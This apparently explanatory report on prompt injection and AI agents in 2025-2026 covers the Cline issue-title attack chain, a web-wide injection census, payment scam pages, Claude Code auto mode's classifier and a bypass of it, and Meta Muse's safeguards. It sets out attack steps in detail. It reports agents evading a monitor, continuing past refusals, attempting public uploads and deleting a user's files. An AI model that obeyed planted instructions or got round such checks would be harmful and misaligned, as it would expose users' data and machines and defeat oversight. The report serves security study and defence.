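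This reply is a much better comparison than phishing, but accepting it means conceding much of The Decoder's argument. The company that built the system sets the refund limit, not the employee or the customer, so by this comparison the vendor has to limit the damage as well as train the model. The comparison also implies a standard that browser agents don't yet meet. No sensible company would let an employee who talks to strangers all day read the owner's email and use every account the owner is logged in to. Logged-out mode imposes a limit of that kind, but Atlas leaves users to choose it, and mbgsec doubted that many would with logged-in mode readily available.

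## The tampered Cline release and other attacks outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, the GitHub attack and the theft of a login code through Comet were demonstrations by researchers, and nobody lost anything. In early 2026 an unknown person attacked Cline, a company whose open-source programming agent had reached five million installs, and released a tampered version of its software. The attack appears to have begun with the title of a bug report.

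### From an issue title to the release process

GitHub can run automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary computers when something happens in a repository. On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow that started Claude Opus 4.5 whenever anyone opened an issue, to analyse the issue and write a first reply. Claude could run commands, edit files and browse the web. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. A stranger's words therefore reached Claude labelled as part of Cline's own instructions, so even a model that ranked text perfectly by its role label could have followed them.

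Khan tested this on a copy of the repository. He wrote a title telling Claude that it had to install a helper program before continuing. The program's address began with Cline's name but could lead to files an outsider controlled. Claude installed the program in every test, and the installation automatically ran Khan's script, so Claude had no chance to inspect it first.

The damage still looked limited at this point. The workflow could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret within direct reach was the key that paid for Claude. But all the workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache, a store of files such as downloaded libraries that saves them from fetching the same things every time. Khan and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describe how an attacker could use it:

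1. The issue title gets Claude to run the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. It can't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache exceeds that size.
3. The code saves tampered libraries under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow expects.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow loads the tampered libraries, which steal Cline's publishing credentials.

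The second step had become much easier a month before Cline added its agent, when GitHub began clearing oversized caches more often than once every 24 hours on 20 November 2025. The stolen credentials were meant for nightly test versions, but they also worked for ordinary releases. For example, npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages, ties a credential to a package, and Cline used the same package for both.

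Someone who checked only the agent's own permissions would have missed this. The agent never held the publishing credentials and had almost no private data to leak. The nightly workflow held those credentials and trusted files that the agent could write. That workflow, which contained no language model, was the confused deputy in this attack.

### How the attack unfolded

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
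| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and to the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | A user called glthub-actions opens an issue on Cline's repository with an injection in the title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly workflow fails in a way that suggests a tampered cache |
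| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old credential to publish version 2.3.0 on npm |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm credential on 9 February. It checked its work on a management page that showed no active credentials, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

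*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) shows that the attack came twelve days before Khan's article, so the article could not have been the attacker's source. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity and found that its title copied Khan's test text, which was visible in the public repository where Khan ran his tests. The day before the attack, the same account had attacked a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

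SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential. The evidence that the thief got it through the injection is circumstantial but strong. The planted title had already worked in Khan's tests, and the nightly workflow began failing three days after the title appeared.

### What the tampered version did

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. The only change from the previous version was an added line that installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Irarrázaval used in his contest. Cline found that its own program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version and that nobody had taken any user data. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes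 the overall impact as low.

The security company grith was about to launch a product for protecting coding agents when it published *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The figure counts downloads, which may exceed the number of developer machines because automated systems also download packages and one developer may do so several times. "Compromised" also suggests something worse than the unwanted installation of a legitimate program.

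Bargury, by contrast, thought Cline had understated the incident. Cline called it an "unauthorized" publication of low severity, while he thought the severity was as high as it could be. They disagreed because Cline was describing what the release did and Bargury was describing what its author could have done. Khan had warned that someone with Cline's credentials for Microsoft's VS Code marketplace could send malicious software to millions of developers, many of whose editors would install it automatically. Cline cancelled those credentials on 9 February and found no unauthorised versions on the marketplace. But in the twelve days before that, its users may have escaped harm mainly because the attacker had no interest in harming them.

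Cline removed the agent entirely and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also gave one of the clearest explanations of the mistake, which a programmer who has never heard of prompt injection would understand at once. The company wrote that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text in such a workflow is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

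### Counting planted instructions

The Cline attacker targeted one company, but hostile text on public web pages can reach any agent that reads them. To measure how much of it there is, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After removing these, the researchers had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

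That is about eight pages in every million. The researchers call injection "widespread", which is hard to reconcile with this figure, though they treat their count as a lower limit. The search could miss text in other languages, text behind a login, pages that show the injection only to AI agents, and injections that avoid the usual phrases, as the EchoLeak email did. The count therefore mainly measures crude attacks, which current models resist best.

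Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and some have more than one:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
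| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, and most of the text was aimed at programs that collect web pages in bulk. Only 1.4% came from users' comments, the route that Brave used against Comet. Much of what the study found is thus closer to a notice telling these programs to stay away than to an attack. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, mainly because they were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. The researchers found copies from a year earlier for some of the pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

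The researchers then tested 100 different injections by having thirteen models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text. For closed models such as GPT, it was 0.6% overall. Plain text removes the formatting that would show a model that a sentence was hidden. The original page code kept that formatting but was sometimes too long for the model's context window, so in some trials the model appeared to resist the injection only because it failed to finish the task. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

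These models had no tools, so the trials don't measure how often an agent would go on to do harm. The number of injections may also have grown since October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Pages that asked for money

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two sets of websites with clearly criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a site in the first set posed as the documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, and gave them a cryptocurrency wallet address to pay. The second set used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling agents to treat it as the authoritative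 site. The criminals had also manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages.

Zscaler sent its own test agent to these sites, running it on each of 26 models. The agent made the payment when running on four of them, including versions of Llama and Gemini. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake site, but only when they didn't have the real one to compare it with.

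There is no comparable evidence that the scam worked on anyone else's agent. According to SC Media, the wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. A Zscaler director suspected that the criminals kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

Some accounts did not make this distinction. SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, is true only of Zscaler's tests. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, says that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The published evidence shows only an attempt, so a researcher who counted entries in that database would wrongly record a successful theft.

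### Instructions from a cloud provider

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, admitted to planting such text itself. A developer was using the company's official command-line tool when ordinary requests began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of the error messages contained about 7,000 characters of English addressed to an AI agent. The text included requests for the user's login name, email address and internet address, and for the agent's own task, instructions and available tools.

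Alibaba Cloud said on 2 December that this was a security measure, triggered by a high rate of requests from the user's agent and meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. Its explanation does not account for the developer also receiving the text in reply to a single request. He disclosed none of the information, and there is no public evidence that any agent did.

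The motive resembles that of the site operators in Khodayari and colleagues' study, many of whom also wanted to identify or deter machines. But Alibaba Cloud asked for its customers' private details, and hardly any of those operators sought such information. The case also shows a weakness in advice to let agents read only trusted sources, because most people would trust the official tool of a company they pay. The developer confirmed that the messages arrived with Alibaba Cloud's valid security certificate, which verifies who sent a message but not whether an agent should obey it.

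### The Instagram takeovers

In June 2026, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot for something it had the power to do. This should not be counted as a prompt injection, because the attackers were the bot's users and did not plant text for it to find while it was helping someone else.

The fault lay in what the bot was allowed to do, so a model that never confused instructions with data would have been just as dangerous in that position. OpenAI's comparison with a customer-service employee fits this case better than any comparison with SQL injection. Ordinary software should require proof of ownership before any person or machine can hand over an account.

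### A month of daily disclosures

In December 2025, two months before the tampered Cline release, Willison (2025) asked in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. He was recommending an essay by Johann Rehberger, who had tried harder than almost anyone to draw attention to the problem.

Rehberger published reports of flaws in AI agents almost daily in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 of them, on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. In one, an injection made GitHub Copilot edit its own settings so that it could run commands without asking the user. In another, Claude Code leaked data through commands for looking up internet addresses, which it could run without approval because they seemed harmless. The 27th described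 stealing data through Cline, and the last demonstrated a virus that spreads between agents.

Rehberger wrote in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that every coding agent he had examined was vulnerable. Some vendors fixed the flaws within days, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. He wanted to raise awareness and help users see through marketing claims.

The series gave programmers specific faults to check and vendors a reason to repair them. Other readers could easily have found 29 similar stories in a month hard to tell apart. None of the stories had a victim, and people who used these products every day without trouble might reasonably have wondered how serious the flaws were.

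### The Challenger comparison

Rehberger's essay is about that reader's reasoning. He borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to describe how an organisation that breaks its safety rules and gets away with it comes to treat the breach as normal. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Space shuttles had flown 24 missions by then. Vice's *How mistakes were made* recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, objected the night before the launch, and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April.

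Rehberger thinks AI companies are doing the same when they let unreliable output trigger important actions and drop human checks because nothing went wrong last time. In his view, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The arithmetic for a run of failed attacks in Irarrázaval's contest applies here too. After 24 flights without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk per flight is

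$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 12\%$$

so the record was compatible with losing one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. It could never have justified much confidence.

A good record means even less for a programmer using an agent than it did for the shuttle. Each shuttle flight put the booster's seals under strain, and engineers had found damage to them on earlier flights. An agent that has worked safely a thousand times may never have been attacked, in which case its defences are untested. The comparison therefore explains well how people become complacent, but it understates how little they can learn from their experience.

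### Has the forecast come true?

On a podcast in January 2026, Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year, as he recounts in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). He said the worst version would be a worm that infects programmers' computers and adds itself to the packages they publish. He included himself among those who give agents almost unlimited access and feel reassured each time nothing goes wrong. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and "every six months it doesn't happen". He gave the same warning on another podcast in 2026, according to Lenny's Newsletter.

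The tampered version of Cline was released six weeks after the January forecast, and the incident closely resembled what had been predicted. A coding agent had apparently followed an injection, which let a stranger publish the package. But the package didn't copy itself or do any serious damage, so the incident was more of a near miss than a disaster.

Some other attacks in 2026 used AI agents without prompt injection. In June, Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported breaches at 14 companies. The agents were following the hacker's instructions, and nobody had hijacked them. The same seems to be true of a data theft in Spain, which Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, described in September as the country's first breach by an AI agent. Research teams carried out all four July attacks in Constantin's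 article. In August, however, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection.

None of these incidents amounts to the disaster that Willison described, but the year he gave runs until early January 2027. His prediction is hard to confirm or refute because it has no fixed threshold. EchoLeak and Cline both made headlines, which is all that his six-monthly forecast strictly requires. "Real economic harm" is a higher standard, and a comparison with Challenger suggests one higher still.

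### What failed forecasts do to credibility

Some loss of confidence in such a forecast is rational. Suppose that a reader starts out undecided between two views. On the first, a major attack has a 30% chance of happening in any half-year. On the second, the chance is 2%. After six half-years without an attack, the reader's confidence in the first view should fall from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7^6}{0.5 \times 0.7^6 + 0.5 \times 0.98^6} \approx 12\%$$

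This assumes that the risk stays the same, but for agents it has almost certainly changed. In 2023 few people had an assistant that could run commands or send email, so we can infer little about 2026 from a quiet 2023. More capable agents raise the risk, while models that are harder to hijack lower it, and nobody knows the balance well enough to predict when a disaster will happen.

Researchers have repeatedly confirmed that agents are vulnerable, and Willison's explanation of the cause has held up well. His failed forecasts don't count against the vulnerability itself, because they were about how soon someone would exploit it on a large scale. That depends on criminals' skills, their other opportunities and the money to be made. But the public hears the claim and the forecast from the same person, often in the same sentence, and may discard both when the forecast fails.

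The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* notes that after air and space disasters, well-placed observers often know almost at once what went wrong, and sometimes had already been warning of exactly that kind of disaster. This is some reason not to dismiss a warning because its predicted date was wrong. It doesn't show that most such warnings come true, because investigators look for earlier warnings only after a crash.

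Warnings can also look mistaken because they prevented what they predicted. Vendors fixed many of the flaws Rehberger reported, and we can't know which ones criminals would have used. Warnings work best when they specify what to change. Khan's report to Cline on 1 January identified one faulty workflow rather than predicting a disaster for the industry, and Cline had 27 days to switch that workflow off before the attacker opened an issue.

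## Claude Code's auto mode: replacing human approval with a second model

Cline had let its agent run commands without asking anyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on a programmer's own computer, and at first it asked by default for approval before changing a file or running a command. In principle this defeats any injection, because the user can refuse the attacker's command, but the user has to read the command first, perhaps after approving fifty harmless ones.

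### How people answer approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to say no when they are paying attention. But many users also limit the prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

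Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests, interviewing 18 and surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar things. Another thought careful reading defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

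These answers are self-reported, so actual behaviour is probably worse. Most respondents (76.6%) did say they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. That helps against a crude attack, but an attacker can try to make the dangerous step look routine.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because users may just be tired or facing a deadline. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped, the person supervising it had usually approved the action explicitly.

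One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that lets it write inside the project's folder and denies it network access by default (InfoQ, 2026). Commands that stay within those limits can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. But a sandbox takes work to maintain, because the user has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer requires an opening in the sandbox.

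### What the second model sees

Auto mode, which Anthropic released on 24 March 2026, uses a classifier instead of the user to decide whether to allow an action. According to the documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's task, target systems it doesn't recognise as trusted, or appear to be driven by hostile content in a file or web page. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whichever model was doing the programming.

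Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out what happens when Claude proposes an action:

1. Claude Code allows reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project, without consulting the classifier.
2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and decides.
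4. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A separate probe scans whatever the tools return. If a web page or file seems to contain an injection attempt, the probe adds a warning before Claude reads it.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the tools' results because hostile text arrives in them. Suppose a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and Claude obeys. The classifier doesn't see the file, but it does see that Claude is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough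 to block the call.

This avoids the problem Måløy raised about Copilot, that hostile text may influence the model screening it. But the classifier also lacks facts found only in the results. If Claude tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

The rules are in ordinary English. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode includes these defaults:

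| Kind of rule | Example | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Sending private data to an outside destination | Nothing, while auto mode is on |
| Soft block | Force-pushing, which can overwrite a repository's shared history; downloading a script and running it immediately | An exception, or a specific request from the user |
| Allowed | Pushing ordinary changes to the repository Claude is working in | A user's own rule that requires a prompt |

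A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Some defaults have become looser. In March the classifier blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch, and now it allows them.

Willison was unconvinced at launch and still wanted a sandbox by default. One default exception let Claude install any package that a project already listed. He pointed out that this would not protect users if an attacker had tampered with the package, as had happened to one called LiteLLM that same morning.

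Anthropic's own results in March partly supported him. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approval prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

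### One dangerous command among the routine ones

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it has since also become the starting mode on other plans, from version 2.1.283, for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The argument for the change was that few users review as carefully as the reviewers described in the March article, and a large experiment supported that argument.

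A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

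| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If people and auto mode had both checked every command, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. The people were so inattentive that adding their check would have stopped only six more.

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, so even at the start they approved about five in six. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. People might be more careful on their own computers, though a deadline could make them less careful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that even a considerable difference in care would not close it.

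The 89% also calls for some caution, because the classifier missed one in nine commands that were clearly dangerous. The test also compared only what each side caught, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The figure should therefore be read alongside the 0.4% of ordinary actions that auto mode wrongly blocked in March.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users weren't assigned to a mode, and because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in each mode overall.

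Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he worried more about an attacker hijacking an agent than about an agent damaging something by accident, and the experiment with the testers involved no attacker.

### What 720 failed attacks show

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. A successful attack would have led to data theft, fraud or some other irreversible harm. Anthropic reports that all 720 attempts failed against the three Claude models tested in auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5).

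Each of the three models almost certainly faced all 720 attempts, although Anthropic's wording could also mean that they shared them. With all permission checks switched off, the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. One success in 720 attempts would be 0.14%, so the total must have been larger, and two successes in 2,160 attempts (3 × 720) would give 0.09%. The same attacks hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time in Codex's comparable mode and 19.03% of the time with full access, rates that match 42 and 137 successes out of 720.

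The 3/*n* rule that put a limit on Irarrázaval's email contest gives two answers for each model, depending on what counts as a test:

$$\frac{3}{720} \approx 0.4\% \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{72} \approx 4\%$$

The first treats every attempt as independent. But the ten runs of a scenario repeat the same attack, and a model that has resisted it nine times will probably resist it the tenth. For estimating the risk from an attack nobody has tried yet, the 720 runs are therefore closer to 72 pieces of evidence than to 720. A fairer estimate is that attacks like these might still work within ten tries in up to about 4% of scenarios.

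The condition "like these" is important because the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and nobody revised them against the newer models or auto mode. Nasr and colleagues found that this kind of revision broke most published defences.

The test also shows very little about auto mode. Without it, the models resisted all but about two of 2,160 attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The zero successful attacks with auto mode on were mostly due to the models' training. In an earlier, harder test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

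Anthropic's staff were confident. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, joked that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it, but wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell programmers to fetch files, before running the tests, with a helper program that actually steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop that. Khan had used much the same trick on Cline's agent.

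### Rehberger's archive

On 26 August, twelve days after auto mode became the default, Johann Rehberger published an attack on it. He asked Claude Code, running on Opus 5, to summarise a web page. The site led Claude to download an archive of encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the untrusted program and wrote its own decoder. When Claude ran that decoder, a file that Rehberger had put in the archive loaded in place of a standard part of the programming language. This ran Rehberger's code on the user's computer, where it fetched another program from the internet and opened the calculator as a harmless sign that the attack had worked.

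Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger tested three variants of the attack five times each, and that they worked three, three and four times. Ten successes in fifteen runs are enough to show that the attack works, but not to measure precisely how often. The widely repeated figure of 80% comes from the most successful variant, whose true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive".

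The classifier allowed each of Claude's steps because each was reasonable on its own. It also wasn't shown tool results, which probably made the attack harder to catch. Auto mode's designers had planned for Claude writing harmful code to a file and then running it, but here Claude's code was harmless and the harmful code came in the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command.

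Willison first described this as breaking auto mode's protection against prompt injection. On Lobste.rs, a discussion site for programmers, a reader called hyperpape objected that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack". That seems right, because Rehberger arranged files and error messages so that Claude's sensible decisions led to the result he wanted.

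The distinction affects which defenses would help. A model that could perfectly tell its user's instructions from a stranger's text could still have fallen for this, and a probe looking for planted instructions would have found none. For the same reason, Rehberger's success doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which was about injections. The user is harmed either way, because an attacker's program is running on their computer. Auto mode is vulnerable to injections too. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how instructions planted in a software library got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode, with Sonnet 5 among the models affected.

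### A sandbox, a classifier or both

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports his paraphrase of the company's position, that auto mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier ...". He concluded that people should run unattended agents in a sandbox or a separate virtual machine, restrict their network access, and keep passwords and keys out of the agents' reach. His program could still have started inside a sandbox, but without network access it couldn't have fetched its second part or sent anything back.

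Sandboxes have gaps too. Crosley recommends them but cites the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that an agent needs outside information to be useful, so its sandbox must have an opening, and something has to judge what passes through. In September, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, which the agent's restrictions had left open.

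A sandbox limits the damage from an attack that nobody foresaw. A classifier can often detect whether the user wanted a file inside the project deleted, which a sandbox can't do. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user. A sandbox would have stopped the upload only if it blocked that website. Crosley advises programmers to keep auto mode on and add a sandbox around it, which fits the evidence better than choosing between them. Turning auto mode off would return most people to prompts that they approve 97% of the time.

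The instruction not to work around a block is only a request to a model. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way past the refusal. EvasionBench, a September test cited by Crosley, gave agents tasks that required a forbidden operation, and the agents knew that a monitor was watching. Nobody told them to evade the monitor, but some did so within three tries on as many as 88% of the tasks.

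At the end of its August article, Anthropic warns programmers that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and that they should still review high-stakes changes themselves. The company's engineers write more bluntly in an article on containing Claude that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". But the update that Anthropic added in October, when it extended auto mode to most of its apps, tells users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". The experiment described further down the same page found that one in nine clearly dangerous commands went ahead. Rehberger saw mixed messages in Anthropic advertising a zero success rate for attacks and then treating a working attack as outside what it promises for the feature. Crosley thinks the second position is the honest one and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

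## OpenClaw and Meta Muse: personal agents for the public

In 2026, agents with powers similar to Claude Code's reached people who, unlike programmers, can't read the commands an agent is about to run. These users also have more to lose, because the agents work across their email, calendar, payments and files.

### An agent that people installed themselves

OpenClaw was the first of these agents to spread widely. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it as a free open-source project in November 2025, originally under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read and send email, browse the web, run commands and keep notes about its owner. By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a way of bookmarking projects they like. In February, the person who tampered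 with Cline's release used it to install OpenClaw on other people's machines.

OpenClaw's security documentation warns that prompt injection is unsolved and can arrive in any web page, email or attachment, even if only the owner can send the agent messages. A user who has locked strangers out of the chat might otherwise assume that strangers can't reach the agent. OpenClaw also has a sandbox, which the user has to switch on. The documentation, as quoted in Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, describes it as imperfect but useful "when the model does something dumb". These warnings are accurate, but because they are in the documentation, a newcomer who installs the agent by following a video may never see them.

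In early February, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw were open to attacks and data leaks. It told organisations to check whether their copies were reachable from the internet and who could log in. This was sound advice, but it doesn't address prompt injection, because even a well-configured agent reads its owner's email, which may contain malicious instructions. The agent that withstood 6,000 hostile emails in Irarrázaval's contest was an OpenClaw agent, but it ran on a strong model, and OpenClaw lets users choose the model.

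The best-known OpenClaw mishap involved no attacker and happened to an expert, Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), she posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Other accounts say it deleted emails from her inbox.

### Meta's agent for everyone

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Katie Paul of Reuters, Meta modelled it on OpenClaw, and it can connect to a person's email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps. Muse has a free version, and using it is like texting someone. Users don't have to configure anything before starting, so Meta makes most of the security decisions. This largely avoids the problem Willison had complained about with MCP, that it leaves such decisions to users.

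*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains those decisions. Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, but Sheasha, a Meta vice-president, expects it to make mistakes and sometimes to face attacks through the data it reads. Meta therefore assumes that "the agent may be under attack" and tries to limit the harm if it is.

Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on Meta's servers. Inside it, the agent works in a container, a closed-off area with its own files, its own network connection and limited access to the operating system. The more sensitive parts are on the same virtual machine but outside the container:

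- The credential store holds the passwords and access tokens for the user's accounts. The agent can use the accounts but never sees the real credentials.
- A set of classifiers checks what goes into and comes out of the model, partly to spot injection attempts.
- Sentinel, a separate monitor, controls everything the agent sends out.

When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Axios reports that Meta's executives worried about people approving requests by reflex, so Muse asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. A user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

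Muse has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so by that rule it needs supervision from a person or another reliable check. Sentinel is that check for everything the user isn't asked about, so the agent's safety depends heavily on how reliable Sentinel is.

At launch, Meta also offered rewards to anyone who found a flaw, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

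### One malicious page

On 20 November, the security company NebuSec showed that a single web page could get past these protections. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, an article for German software professionals, breaks the attack into three steps:

| Protection | How the researchers got past it | What they gained |
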